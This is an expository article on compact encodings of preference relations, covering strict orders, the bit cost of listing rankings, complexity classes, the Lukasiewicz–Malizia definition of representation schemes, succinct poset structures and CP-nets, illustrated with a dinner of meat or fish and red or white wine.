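# Compact Encodings of Preference Relations and How Their Size Is Measured

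## What is a preference relation, and why not write it out in full?

A preference relation records, for each pair of options, whether a person prefers one to the other. Economists and decision theorists use it as their basic description of what someone wants. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, have rarely asked how to write these relations down. This is partly because their sets of candidates are usually small, as Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018) note in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*. A ranking of five candidates for mayor, for example, is short enough to write out in full on a ballot paper.

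The length of a full list becomes a serious problem when each option is a combination of choices, such as a menu, a travel plan or a set of answers to a dozen referendum questions, because every further yes-or-no choice doubles the number of combinations. Researchers in artificial intelligence and in computational social choice (the part of social choice theory that uses tools from computer science) have designed compact languages for this case. An encoding in such a language is a short description from which a program can work out how any two options compare. A CP-net, one of the most studied kinds, is a graph of the choices with a small table for each. Much of the theory concerns how short these descriptions can be and how much computation a program needs to recover a preference from them.

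### Features, outcomes and a dinner

A feature is one of the variables that make up an option. An outcome is one complete option, with a value for every feature. Take a dinner with two features: the main dish is meat (m) or fish (f), and the wine is red (r) or white (w). That gives four outcomes, and suppose a guest ranks them, from best to worst,

mr, mw, fw, fr.

Lukasiewicz and Malizia use a dinner like this as their running example. The guest prefers any meat dinner to any fish dinner, and prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish. Because the preferred wine depends on the dish, a host cannot ask about the dish and the wine separately and combine the answers.

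*Compact preference representation and combinatorial vote* (Lang, 2004) gives a larger example. A group must agree on a first course, a main course, a dessert and a wine, with six candidates for each, which makes 6^4 = 1,296 possible menus. The group could choose each item separately if nobody's preference for one depended on the others, but one diner wants mushroom risotto to start unless the main course is vegetable curry, in which case they want smoked salmon.

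Most of the theory assumes binary features, which have exactly two values, so n features give 2^n outcomes. This assumption loses little generality because, as Lang points out, log2(k) binary features, rounded up, can encode one feature with k values. Three binary features can therefore encode a choice among six starters. The menu then needs twelve binary features, and a side condition has to exclude the 2,800 of their 4,096 combinations that correspond to no menu.

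### Strict orders, gaps and ties

A preference relation R is a set of ordered pairs of outcomes. The pair (α, β) belongs to R when the person prefers α to β, usually written α ≻ β, or "α beats β". The dinner guest's relation has six pairs: (mr, mw), (mr, fw), (mr, fr), (mw, fw), (mw, fr) and (fw, fr).

Lukasiewicz and Malizia require R to be a strict order, which means that it has these properties:

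- No outcome beats itself (irreflexivity).
- If α beats β, then β does not beat α (asymmetry).
- If α beats β and β beats γ, then α beats γ (transitivity).

Asymmetry follows from the other two properties, but listing it does no harm. Transitivity already makes the relation a little shorter to write, because once the guest has stated mr ≻ mw, mw ≻ fw and fw ≻ fr, the remaining three pairs follow.

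A strict order that ranks every pair of outcomes is called a linear order, or ranking. The guest's relation is a linear order, but many relations are not. Suppose a second guest wants red with meat and white with fish, but has no view on meat versus fish. This relation has only two pairs, (mr, mw) and (fw, fr). The outcomes mr and fw are incomparable because the guest has neither ranked one above the other nor called them equally good.

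When some outcomes are incomparable, "best" can mean two things. An outcome is optimal if no other outcome beats it, and it is the optimum if it beats all the others. For the first guest, mr is both. For the second guest, mr and fw are both optimal and there is no optimum. There is at most one optimum, since two would have to beat each other. Any finite strict order has at least one optimal outcome, because repeatedly moving to a better outcome can neither go on forever nor return to an earlier one. If there is only one optimal outcome, every such sequence of moves ends there, so it is the optimum.

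A strict order cannot express that two outcomes are equally good. Lang therefore starts from the relation "at least as good as", written ≽, and requires only that it be transitive and that every outcome be at least as good as itself, which makes it a preorder. Strict preference, α ≻ β, then means that α ≽ β holds and β ≽ α does not, while indifference, α ~ β, means that both hold. If neither holds, the two outcomes are incomparable. Some papers, such as *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (2016), also require completeness, meaning that α ≽ β or β ≽ α holds for every pair. Completeness rules out incomparable outcomes but still allows ties, so a guest's relation might be written mr, {mw, fw}, fr, with the tied dinners in braces.

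A tie and a gap behave differently, although a strict order represents both as a missing pair. If a guest is indifferent between fw and mr, and also between fw and mw, then by transitivity the guest is indifferent between mr and mw. A guest who prefers red with meat therefore cannot have both ties. But fw can be incomparable with both mr and mw while mr is preferred to mw, as is the case for the second guest. Unless stated otherwise, "preference relation" means a strict order.

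### What a full list costs

The simplest encoding is explicit listing, which means writing out the whole relation as a ranking or a table of pairs. This is easy for four dinners, but each extra binary feature doubles the number of outcomes, m, and roughly quadruples the number of pairs, m(m − 1)/2.

| Binary features | Outcomes | Pairs | Bits for one linear order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
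| 10 | 1,024 | 523,776 | about 8,770 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 5.5 × 10^11 | about 19.5 million |
| 40 | about 1.1 × 10^12 | about 6 × 10^23 | about 4.2 × 10^13 |

The last column comes from counting the possible linear orders. There are m candidates for first place, m − 1 for second and so on, so there are m! orders (24 for the four dinners). Identifying one of them takes log2(m!) bits, rounded up, because each bit can at best halve the number of remaining possibilities. A standard approximation for log2(m!) is m × (log2(m) − 1.44). With 20 features, that is 18.56 bits for each of the 1,048,576 outcomes, or 19.5 million bits in all.

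A ranked list that gives each outcome a 20-bit name takes 21 million bits, or 2.6 megabytes. This is within eight per cent of the minimum, so refining the format would save little. A table with one bit per pair of outcomes takes about 69 gigabytes for the same ranking.

A computer can easily store those 2.6 megabytes, so 20 features alone do not make listing impossible, but 40 features need some 5 terabytes per person. For people, listing becomes impractical with far fewer features. Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues (2008), in *Preference Handling in Combinatorial Domains*, consider ten binary issues and conclude that voters would not want to spend a few hours enumerating 1,024 alternatives. Real ballots have reached that size. Jérôme Lang and Lirong Xia, in their chapter of the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* by Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues (2016), mention that Californians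 had eleven propositions to decide on the day of the 2012 presidential election, which makes 2,048 possible results. Assigning numbers to outcomes instead of ranking them does not avoid the problem. A table that gives a value to every bundle of 20 goods has over a million entries, as Endriss (2010) points out in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*.

Everything so far concerns linear orders, but relations with incomparable outcomes can take many more bits to write out. We can split the m outcomes into an upper and a lower half, leave outcomes within the same half incomparable, and choose freely, for each of the (m/2)² pairs with one outcome from each half, whether the upper outcome beats the lower one or the two are incomparable. The result is always a strict order, because no outcome both beats one outcome and is beaten by another, so transitivity never requires any further comparisons. There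 are therefore at least 2^(m²/4) strict orders on m outcomes, and identifying one can take m²/4 bits. For 20 features that is about 2.7 × 10^11 bits, some 14,000 times the figure for a linear order. Several compact languages, including CP-nets, produce relations with incomparable outcomes.

### No language is short on everything

No language can avoid the blow-up for every relation. There are 2^k strings of exactly k bits, so there are 2^(s+1) − 1 strings of at most s bits. Different relations need different strings, because a program reading a shared string would get at least one of them wrong. A language that covers all m! linear orders must therefore use more than log2(m!) − 1 bits on at least one of them. Varying the length of the descriptions saves about one bit in the worst case. Lang and Xia give the short version of this argument in a footnote, saying that a language that can express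 every ranking needs a size exponential in the number of features for some rankings.

Nearly all rankings lack a short description. Suppose a language uses at most a million bits per description, about a twentieth of the 19.5 million needed for an arbitrary ranking. It can then describe fewer than 2^1,000,001 of the roughly 2^19,458,756 rankings of the outcomes, a share below one in 2^18,000,000.

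Compact languages are still useful because people's preferences are not random. Suppose the dinner has 20 binary features, such as the cheese, the music and the seating. A guest who says "with meat, red rather than white, everything else being equal" ranks 2^18 = 262,144 pairs of dinners, one for each setting of the other 18 features. *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages* (2024) describes languages in which a short statement like this can represent exponentially many pairs.

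According to Lang and Xia, a designer must choose between a language that can express every relation but needs impractically long descriptions for some, and one that keeps descriptions short but covers only a restricted class of relations. Explicit listing is worse because, as Chevaleyre and colleagues observe, it is exponentially large every time, even for a person whose preferences could be described in two sentences. Whether real people's preferences have the regularities that a given language exploits is an empirical question that counting strings cannot settle.

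### Computing time and the complexity classes

A short encoding is of little use if comparing two outcomes takes too long, so the theory must also measure computing time. Complexity theory counts an algorithm's steps as a function of L, the length of its input in bits. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of L, such as L^2 or L^3. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any polynomial. At L = 60, L^2 is 3,600, while 2^60 is more than 10^18, and a machine that does a billion steps per second would need over 36 years to do that many. Because the measure depends on the length of the input, the same question can count as easy on a long explicit list and hard on a short encoding.

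The classes below group decision problems, which are questions with a yes-or-no answer. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP contains those in which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula that combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" is true under some assignment of truth values. Finding such an assignment may be laborious, but checking one only requires substituting its values into the formula and evaluating it.

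In co-NP, every "no" answer has a certificate. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" is in co-NP because a satisfying assignment proves the answer is no. "Is this dinner optimal?" is also in co-NP, provided that two dinners can be compared quickly, because one better dinner proves the answer is no. P is contained in both NP and co-NP.

Complexity theorists compare problems using reductions. A polynomial-time reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast procedure that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for B would also solve A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Satisfiability is NP-complete. Hardness and completeness are defined the same way for the other classes.

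A polynomial-time algorithm for any one NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP, so P and NP would be the same class. Most researchers believe that the two differ, but Maier (2026) reported in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* in late November 2026 that nobody had proved it since the question arose in 1971. Showing that a problem is NP-complete therefore gives strong evidence, but not proof, that it has no fast algorithm.

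Some questions about preferences seem harder still because they nest "there is" and "for every". An example is whether there is an outcome x such that, for every outcome y, some easily checked condition holds. The polynomial hierarchy sorts such questions by how often the two phrases alternate. NP and co-NP are on its first level. On the second are Σ₂ᴾ, for questions that begin with "there is", and Π₂ᴾ, for questions that begin with "for every". PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time, contains the whole hierarchy.

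## What does a representation scheme consist of?

A sorted list, a CP-net and a computer program can all describe the same guest's preferences. Comparing them for length and speed takes a definition that covers them all, and Lukasiewicz and Malizia supply one. A preference representation scheme, S, has these parts:

- C(S) is the class of preference relations that the scheme can encode.
- ξ, the representation function, takes each relation R in the class to its encoding, ξ(R).
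- Pref, the preference test, takes an encoding and two outcomes and returns 1 or 0.

For every R in C(S) and all outcomes α and β, Pref(ξ(R), α, β) must be 1 if α ≻ β in R and 0 otherwise. Both ξ and Pref must be computable, meaning that some program computes each in finite time, however long. The encoding size, ‖ξ(R)‖, is the number of bits in ξ(R).

### What each part contributes

A claim about encoding size means little unless it specifies the class C(S) of relations to be encoded. Suppose C(S) contains only the dinner ranking mr ≻ mw ≻ fw ≻ fr. The encoding can then be the empty string, because Pref can have all the answers built in. If C(S) instead contains all 24 rankings of the four dinners, a fixed-length code needs five bits.

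Pref gives the strings their meaning, and two tests can assign different relations to the same string. Suppose a CP-net's tables rank meat above fish, red above white with meat, and white above red with fish. Under the usual test, one dinner beats another if a chain of improving flips (changes of one feature to the value ranked higher in its table) leads from the second to the first. This yields the ranking above, with fw ahead of fr. Another test compares dinners by rank, the smallest number of improving flips needed to reach the optimum. Under this test, mr has rank 0, mw and fr have rank 1, and fw has rank 2, so fr beats fw.

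The two tests also differ in computational difficulty. In a 2022 paper on voting with CP-nets, Lukasiewicz and Malizia proved that in an acyclic net (one whose graph has no cycles) with binary features, an outcome's rank is the number of features on which it differs from the optimum. A program can count these features in polynomial time, whereas the usual test is NP-hard.

Pref must also be the same program for every relation in the class. If it could vary with the relation, it could contain the relation, and every encoding could be empty.

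Some encodings have no such test. Joseph (2008), in *Global Preferential Consistency for the Topological Sorting-Based Maximal Spanning Tree Problem*, describes preferences over the spanning trees of a graph, which are sets of edges that connect all its points without forming a loop. The encoding is a preference relation on single edges. In one example with eight trees, the edge preferences imply that two of the trees are each preferred to all of the other six. They don't determine whether those two are tied or incomparable, or how the trees compare in any of the 15 pairs among the other six. A program can use the encoding to find a best tree quickly, but no Pref function can exist for it because it fits many different relations over the trees.

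The representation function ξ determines which string encodes R, so ‖ξ(R)‖ has a definite value. The definition sets no limit on how long ξ may take to run. The input to ξ is a relation over 2^n outcomes, and even reading it takes time exponential in n. In practice nobody needs to run ξ, because people state a few preferences and a program builds the encoding from those.

### The dinner in four schemes

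Two bits can represent each dinner. The first is 1 for meat and 0 for fish, and the second is 1 for red wine and 0 for white. The ranking mr, mw, fw, fr becomes 11, 10, 00, 01.

A sorted list stores that in eight bits. Pref runs through the list and returns 1 if it meets α before β. With 20 features the list has a million entries, so scanning it is slow, but a little extra space makes the scan unnecessary. *Space-Efficient Data Structure for Posets with Applications* (Yanagita, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) describes a known structure that stores m items in a given order in (1 + ε) × m log2(m) + m bits, plus smaller terms, where the designer chooses ε between 0 and 1. It finds the place of any item in time proportional to 1/ε. With 20 features and ε = 0.1, it takes about 24 million bits, compared with 21 million for the sorted list.

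A matrix has a row and a column for every dinner, and a 1 wherever the row's dinner is preferred to the column's. If the dinners are listed from most to least preferred, the rows are 0111, 0011, 0001 and 0000. Pref looks up a single bit. A matrix can also represent the preferences of the second guest, who has no view on meat versus fish, with the rows 0100, 0000, 0001 and 0000.

A utility table gives each dinner a number, such as 3, 2, 1 or 0, and Pref returns 1 if α's number is larger. Equal numbers express a tie, but no table fits the second guest, for whom fw is incomparable with both mr and mw. fw would need the same number as both, but mr and mw need different numbers because the guest prefers mr to mw. Giving each outcome several numbers solves this. Joseph mentions a rule, common in multi-criteria optimisation, that one outcome is at least as good as another if it does at least as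 well on every number. Under this rule, the pairs (3, 1) for mr, (2, 0) for mw, (1, 3) for fw and (0, 2) for fr represent the second guest's preferences exactly.

The fourth scheme stores a Boolean circuit, a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates. The circuit takes the bits of both outcomes as input and outputs 1 if it ranks α above β. Let α be a₁a₂ and β be b₁b₂. For the first guest the circuit computes

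(a₁ ∧ ¬b₁) ∨ (a₁ ∧ b₁ ∧ a₂ ∧ ¬b₂) ∨ (¬a₁ ∧ ¬b₁ ∧ ¬a₂ ∧ b₂).

The first bracket compares meat with fish, the second compares red wine with white when both dinners have meat, and the third compares white wine with red when both have fish. Pref evaluates the gates one by one. The thirteen gates and their wiring take about 150 bits, far more than the list needs.

Circuits save space when there are many features and the preferences follow a pattern. Suppose a guest compares 20-feature dinners by the first feature on which they differ, always preferring the value 1. A circuit can compare two dinners by working from the last feature to the first, using five gates per feature. That makes 100 gates, which take about 1,800 bits to encode.

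| Scheme | Relations covered | Bits for the four dinners | Bits with 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted list | rankings | 8 | 21 million |
| Matrix | all strict orders | 16 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| Utility table | rankings with ties | 8 | 21 million |
| Circuit | all strict orders | about 150 | 1,800 for the feature-by-feature order, over 19 million for nearly all rankings |

Circuits can replace any scheme whose test, Pref, runs in polynomial time. For inputs of a given length, a standard construction turns a polynomial-time program into a circuit of polynomial size. Applying this construction to Pref and fixing the input bits that hold ξ(R) gives a circuit that compares two outcomes.

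The drawback of this generality is that many circuits encode no preference relation. For example, a circuit that always outputs 1 ranks every outcome above itself. Checking a circuit for such faults is co-NP-complete. To show hardness, take any formula φ and build a circuit that outputs 1 exactly when α and β are the same outcome and that outcome makes φ true. The circuit describes a strict order (the empty one) if and only if φ is unsatisfiable. The definition of a scheme avoids the problem by requiring Pref to be correct only on strings that ξ produces, but a program that receives a circuit from an unknown source cannot assume that ξ produced it.

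### How close explicit schemes come to the minimum

Kleitman and Rothschild proved in 1975 that there are 2^(m²/4 + O(m)) strict orders on m outcomes, where O(m) stands for a term at most proportional to m. An encoding for all strict orders therefore needs about m²/4 bits, while the full matrix uses m². Listing each outcome after all those that beat it makes half of the matrix redundant. This leaves m(m − 1)/2 bits, about twice the minimum.

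Munro and Nicholson (2012), in *Succinct Posets*, closed this gap in the limit of large m. "Poset" is short for partially ordered set, which is a set of outcomes with a strict order on it, apart from the convention that each element also counts as related to itself. Their structure takes m²/4 bits plus a term of order m² × log log m / log m, and it answers "does α beat β?" in a constant number of steps, however large m is. The construction goes roughly as follows:

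1. Sort the outcomes into layers by the length of the longest chain of preferences that leads to each. Outcomes in the same layer are incomparable. Merge small neighbouring layers, writing out the preferences between them, until at most about log2(m) layers remain.
2. Find two neighbouring layers with many preferences between them. A theorem about dense graphs guarantees two equally large groups, one in each layer, such that every outcome in one group beats every outcome in the other.
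3. Record how all the other outcomes relate to these two groups, remove the groups, and repeat.
4. When no two neighbouring layers have many preferences between them, merge layers and store the bits in compressed form. Nearly all of them are zeros.

Step 3 needs fewer bits because preference is transitive. Suppose each group has five outcomes and z is an outcome from a better layer. If z beats any of the better five, it must also beat all of the worse five. That leaves 31 patterns in which z beats some of the better group, 31 in which it beats only outcomes in the worse group, and one in which it beats none of the ten. Six bits can distinguish these 63 patterns, whereas ten separate comparisons would take ten bits. An outcome in the same layer as one of the groups is incomparable with that group, so it needs only five bits. In general, the encoding uses about half a bit per pair of outcomes,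 or about m²/4 bits for m²/2 pairs.

At realistic sizes, the guarantee is weaker than it appears. For 20 features, log log m / log m is about 0.22, so even if the lower-order term's unstated constant is only 1, that term is nearly as large as the main one and the structure barely improves on half a matrix. For practical use, Munro and Nicholson recommend other components, which have smaller extra terms but do not answer in constant time. They also extend the result to relations with ties, at the same size.

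Restricting the class saves much more space. The width of a strict order is the size of its largest set of mutually incomparable outcomes. An order of width k splits into k chains, so it is enough to store each outcome's position in its own chain and relative to each of the other chains. Yanagita and colleagues report a size of about m log2(m) + 2mk bits for a structure based on this idea. With 20 features and width 10, that is 42 million bits, or 5 megabytes, compared with 34 gigabytes for m²/4 bits.

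Preferences over combinations of features are often wide, however. Suppose a guest has 20 wishes, one per feature, and prefers one dinner to another if it grants every wish the other grants and at least one more. The 184,756 dinners that grant exactly ten wishes are all incomparable. With k = 184,756, 2mk is 3.9 × 10^11 bits, which is more than m²/4. Yet the guest's preferences fit in 20 bits, one for the preferred value of each feature. Pref then checks that the two dinners differ and that α has the preferred value on every feature where they do. An encoding whose length is close to the minimum for the class of all strict orders can therefore be ten billion times longer than a simple relation requires.

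### When only a "yes" has a short proof

The definition allows Pref any finite running time, so Lukasiewicz and Malizia distinguish schemes by the complexity of Pref. In a P-representation, Pref is in P, so a program can compare two outcomes in time polynomial in the length of the encoding and the outcomes. All the schemes above are P-representations. In an NP-representation, Pref is in NP, so whenever α beats β there is a short certificate of this that a program can check in polynomial time. Every P-representation is also an NP-representation, because a polynomial-time test needs no certificate.

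For CP-nets the certificate is a chain of improving flips. The chain fw, mw, mr proves that mr beats fw, and a program can check each step against one table. The scheme is an NP-representation only if the chains can be short enough. They can be for acyclic nets with binary features in which the number of distinct paths between any two features is at most polynomial in the size of the net. Whether they can be for all acyclic binary nets was still open in 2022. A conjecture by Allen, which Lukasiewicz and Malizia cite, would settle the question if true, because it implies that a chain of length proportional to n² always suffices.

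Membership in NP guarantees short proofs only for "yes" answers. One chain proves that α beats β, but proving that α does not beat β may require ruling out exponentially many chains. Two outcomes are incomparable when neither beats the other. Lukasiewicz and Malizia prove that deciding incomparability is in co-NP for every NP-representation, because if the outcomes are comparable, one beats the other, and the certificate for that preference refutes the claim of incomparability. For the CP-nets just described, the problem is also co-NP-complete, so incomparability has no short proofs in general unless NP and co-NP are equal.

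Negative answers are not hard to prove if the class contains only rankings. If α does not beat a different outcome β, then β must beat α, and a certificate for that preference also proves the negative answer. The test of whether α beats β is then in both NP and co-NP. Incomparable outcomes therefore make negative answers hard to prove, and they also make relations longer to list.

### An idea from coalitional games

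The definition follows a pattern from the theory of coalitional games, in which groups of players earn more together than alone. Such a game assigns a number, the worth, to each of the 2^n coalitions of n players, so writing it out in full raises the same problem of length. *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (Greco, Malizia and colleagues, 2008) defines a compact representation by a class of games, a function ξ that encodes each game, and a worth function that computes the worth of any coalition from the encoding. Ten years later, Malizia and Lukasiewicz replaced the worth function with Pref.

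In a graph game, for example, the encoding is a graph with a weight on each edge, and a coalition's worth is the sum of the weights between its members. In one of the paper's four-player examples, five weights describe the worth of all 16 coalitions. Another language uses rules such as "if a and b are both present, add 5", "if b is present, add 2" and "if a is present without b, add 3". Player a alone is worth 3, player b alone 2, and the two together 7. Greco and colleagues call a representation complete if it covers every game. The rules are complete, so some games need exponentially many of them. Graph games are not complete because they cannot express, for instance, that a coalition is worth 1 exactly when it contains more than half of the players.

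Greco and colleagues object to explicit listing because the exponential length of the input hides how hard a problem is. For the same reason, being a P-representation does not guarantee that an encoding is good. If an encoding's test needs 2^n steps, appending 2^n zeros to the encoding makes it a P-representation. The running time of Pref is therefore informative only alongside ‖ξ(R)‖.

A general definition also lets researchers prove a theorem once for many languages. In coalitional games, for example, a division of the earnings is in the core if no coalition could do better by leaving. Greco and colleagues show that checking this is in co-NP for every NP-representation. The problem is already co-NP-complete for graph games, so moving to a much more powerful NP-representation does not put it in a higher class. Lukasiewicz and Malizia likewise state their theorem on incomparability for all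 NP-representations.

The asymmetry between "yes" and "no" answers arises when NP-representations are extended from games to preferences. In an NP-representation of a game, a nondeterministic machine computes the worth of a coalition, and every successful run must output the same number. A run that outputs 7 therefore proves both that the worth is 7 and that it is not 5. But Pref has only two values, and membership in NP guarantees certificates only for "yes".

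### One relation, many encodings

The function ξ gives each relation one encoding, but most languages allow many encodings of the same relation. For example, the utilities 3, 2, 1, 0 and 40, 30, 20, 10 describe the same ranking. In a CP-net, the wine table can have one row for meat and one for fish even if the guest wants red with both, and a net in which wine does not depend on the main course describes the same relation.

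Lang and Xia, in the handbook by Brandt and colleagues, avoid the problem by reversing the direction of the function. They define a language as a set of admissible strings together with a function that maps each string to the relation it describes. Any number of strings can then describe the same relation, so a relation no longer has a single size, and one has to decide whether to use the length of the shortest string or of the one that someone happened to write.

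Recovering ξ requires choosing one string per relation, and how hard that is depends on the language. With a sorted list or a matrix, each relation has only one string. For utility tables, a convention such as "use consecutive whole numbers from 0" is enough. For acyclic binary CP-nets, one can delete every idle dependence, which is quick because the tables are written out in full. The result is unique because the relation determines which of two outcomes is preferred whenever they differ in a single feature.

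With circuits, ξ could map each relation to its shortest correct circuit, with ties broken alphabetically. This choice is computable, because a program can go through all circuits in order of length and compare each with the relation on every pair of outcomes. But no polynomial-time procedure can turn an arbitrary circuit into the chosen one unless P equals NP. Take a formula φ, add a feature y, and let α be preferred to β exactly when they agree on the variables of φ, those values make φ true, and α has y = 1 while β has y = 0. This relation is always a strict order, and it is empty exactly when φ is unsatisfiable. Such a procedure would therefore solve satisfiability, since we could convert the relation's circuit and check whether the result was the chosen circuit for the empty relation.

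When Lukasiewicz and Malizia compare two schemes, they ask for a fast translation that outputs ξ(R), the encoding the target scheme assigns to R. Taken literally, this requires a translator into circuits to output the one chosen circuit for R, although in practice any circuit for the same relation would do. Their incomparability theorem is not affected, because its proof uses only the certificates that belong to the given encoding and so works for any encoding from which the test gives correct answers.

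Lang and Xia's definition is also looser because it does not require the function from strings to relations to be computable, as Lukasiewicz and Malizia point out in a footnote. For example, the strings could be computer programs, with a program representing the ranking mr, mw, fw, fr if it eventually halts and the reverse ranking if it runs forever. This satisfies the definition because every string describes a definite relation. But no algorithm can tell, for every string, whether mr beats fr, because that would require deciding which programs halt.

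## How does a CP-net encode preferences, and how large is it?

A guest who asks for red wine with meat states a preference about one feature, the wine, under one condition, and leaves the rest of the dinner open. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, stores such statements in a graph with tables, and a rule for combining them determines which outcomes are preferred to which others. The standard definition comes from *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011), which first appeared in 2004.

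### All else being equal

Boutilier and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table was better than a square one for their living room. He was comparing tables of similar height, wood, finish and price, not claiming that every round table beats every square one. Philosophers call this a *ceteris paribus* ("all else being equal") preference. Laing (2020), in *Conditional Preference Networks*, gives a similar example in which someone who prefers leather sofas to fabric ones may still prefer a large new fabric sofa to a small second-hand leather one. Such a preference can also carry a condition, as when someone prefers leather to fabric unless the sofa is a recliner.

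Formally, a feature is preferentially independent of the others if the order of its values stays the same however the others are set. The dinner guest's main dish is preferentially independent, because the guest prefers meat to fish with either wine. The wine is not, because the guest's preferred wine depends on the main dish. It is conditionally preferentially independent given the main dish, because once the dish is settled, no other feature of the dinner affects which wine the guest prefers.

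Statements of this kind are weak. Suppose a guest prefers meat to fish and red wine to white, in both cases all else being equal. If meat with red (mr) is unavailable, the guest must choose between meat with white (mw) and fish with red (fr). The two statements don't determine which the guest prefers, because neither compares dinners that differ in both features.

### The graph and its tables

A CP-net has two components:

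- A directed graph has one node for each feature. An arrow from feature G to feature F means that the guest's preference over the values of F may depend on the value of G. G is then a parent of F.
- Each feature has a table with one row for every combination of its parents' values. The row ranks the feature's own values for that case.

The net for the dinner has a single arrow, from the main dish to the wine, and three rows.

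| Feature | Parents' values | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Main dish | (no parents) | m ≻ f |
| Wine | m | r ≻ w |
| Wine | f | w ≻ r |

A feature can have several parents. In another example from Boutilier and colleagues, someone choosing evening dress prefers black to white for both the jacket and the trousers. They prefer a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match and a white shirt if they differ, because a white shirt would look too colourless with a matching suit and a red one too flashy with a mixed one. The shirt has two parents, so its table has four rows. The jacket and trousers have one row each, so the whole net has six.

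### Chains of improving flips

The dinner net allows four improving flips, each of which changes a single feature:

- fr → fw, because with fish the guest prefers white wine;
- mw → mr, because with meat the guest prefers red wine;
- fw → mw, because the guest prefers meat to fish;
- fr → mr, for the same reason.

A chain of such flips leads from a worse outcome to one that dominates it. The chain fr → fw → mw → mr includes all four dinners, so the three rows determine the guest's complete ranking. Boutilier and colleagues also get a complete ranking from a net of the same shape, with soup in place of the main dish, and call the result somewhat surprising.

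The flip fw → mw causes this. It replaces fish and the right wine with meat and the wrong wine, which is an improvement in the net because the wine stays white. Violating the preference for a parent is therefore worse than violating the preference for its child. The guest never said that meat with the wrong wine beats fish with the right one, but it follows from "meat rather than fish, all else being equal". Ben Amor, Dubois and colleagues (2016), in *Graphical models for preference representation*, call this built-in priority debatable. A host who builds a net from a guest's remarks would be wise to check that comparison with the guest.

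The priority has limits when there are more features. Boutilier and colleagues extend the meal to three courses. The diner prefers meat to fish as the main course, fish soup before meat but vegetable soup before fish, and white wine with fish soup but red with vegetable soup. The net ranks 27 of the 28 pairs of meals. The remaining pair consists of

- fish, vegetable soup and red wine, which violates only the preference for the main course, and
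- meat, vegetable soup and white wine, which violates the preferences for both the soup and the wine.

No chain connects these two meals, so they are incomparable. One violation high in the graph is worse than one violation directly below it, but the tables do not determine whether it is worse than two.

### Every ranking that fits the tables

The second definition of a CP-net's meaning uses complete rankings. A ranking satisfies the net if it agrees with the tables on every pair of outcomes that differ in exactly one feature. The net entails α ≻ β if α is above β in every ranking that satisfies it. Only one of the 24 rankings of the four dinners satisfies the dinner net. Two rankings satisfy the three-course net, and they differ only in the order of the two incomparable meals.

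For acyclic nets, the two definitions give the same relation. One direction holds because every satisfying ranking agrees with each single flip and, since rankings are transitive, with each chain of flips.

For the other direction, suppose that no chain leads from β up to α. Draw an arrow from each outcome to every outcome that one improving flip reaches, then add an arrow from α to β. The added arrow creates no loop, because a loop would require a chain from β to α. The outcomes can therefore be ranked so that every arrow points to a higher place. This ranking satisfies the tables and puts β above α, so the net does not entail α ≻ β.

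This argument works only if the flips contain no loops, which is true in an acyclic net. Boutilier and colleagues prove that every acyclic net has at least one ranking that satisfies it, and their proof constructs one. They take a feature without parents, put all outcomes with its best value first, then those with its second-best value, and so on, and repeat the procedure with the remaining features inside each group.

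If a CP-net's graph contains a loop, there may be no ranking that satisfies the net. Suppose the guest wants the wine to suit the dish but also wants a dish that clashes with the wine. The improving flips then run mr → fr → fw → mw → mr, so every dinner is preferred to itself and no ranking satisfies the net. In such cases, the two definitions of preference can give different results. If we add a third feature, music, which the guest always prefers to silence, no chain of flips leads from a dinner with music to a silent one, so the chain definition gives no preference for silence over music. The definition based on all satisfying rankings does give that preference, because there are no such rankings and every preference therefore holds trivially.

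Other loops are harmless. If the guest wants the dish to suit the wine and the wine to suit the dish, the flips lead to mr and fw, and both are optimal. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* that deciding whether a net's loops are harmless is PSPACE-complete, as is deciding dominance when loops are allowed. Boutilier and colleagues restrict most of their paper to acyclic nets, partly because they found it difficult to think of sensible preferences that need a loop. Merging a loop's features into one feature with more values removes the loop but makes the tables larger. From here on, CP-nets are acyclic unless stated otherwise.

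### Removing an arrow loses a comparison

Now suppose the guest prefers red wine whatever the dish. The wine no longer needs a parent, and the net shrinks to two rows, m ≻ f and r ≻ w. The flips are

- fw → mw and fr → mr for the dish, and
- fw → fr and mw → mr for the wine.

The dinner mr is still the best and fw is still the worst, but no chain of flips connects mw with fr. Changing one into the other would improve one feature and worsen the other, and every flip must be an improvement. Two rankings satisfy the net: mr ≻ mw ≻ fr ≻ fw and mr ≻ fr ≻ mw ≻ fw.

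The simpler net therefore ranks five pairs, while the original ranks six. The guest with the simpler taste in wine has a less complete preference relation because the arrow from dish to wine also gives the dish priority over the wine.

### Rows and bits

Lukasiewicz and Malizia define the size of a net N, written ‖N‖, as the number of bits needed for its features, arrows, values and tables. The tables account for most of it when features have many parents. The table of a feature with k binary parents has 2^k rows, one for each combination of the parents' values. (Their printed formula puts the number of combinations in the exponent, which would give a feature with three binary parents 2^8 = 256 rows instead of 8. This is a mistake, since they allot one row to each combination in the same sentence.) If the feature itself is binary, each row needs only one bit, to record which of the two values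 is better.

In a CP-net over 20 binary features with at most three parents each, every preference table has at most eight rows. At one bit per row, the tables take at most 20 × 8 = 160 bits. Naming a parent takes five bits, so the parent lists take at most 20 × 3 × 5 = 300 bits. The net takes about 460 bits in total, whereas a sorted list of the outcomes takes about 21 million bits. But CP-nets can represent only a small class of preference relations, whereas a list can represent any ranking.

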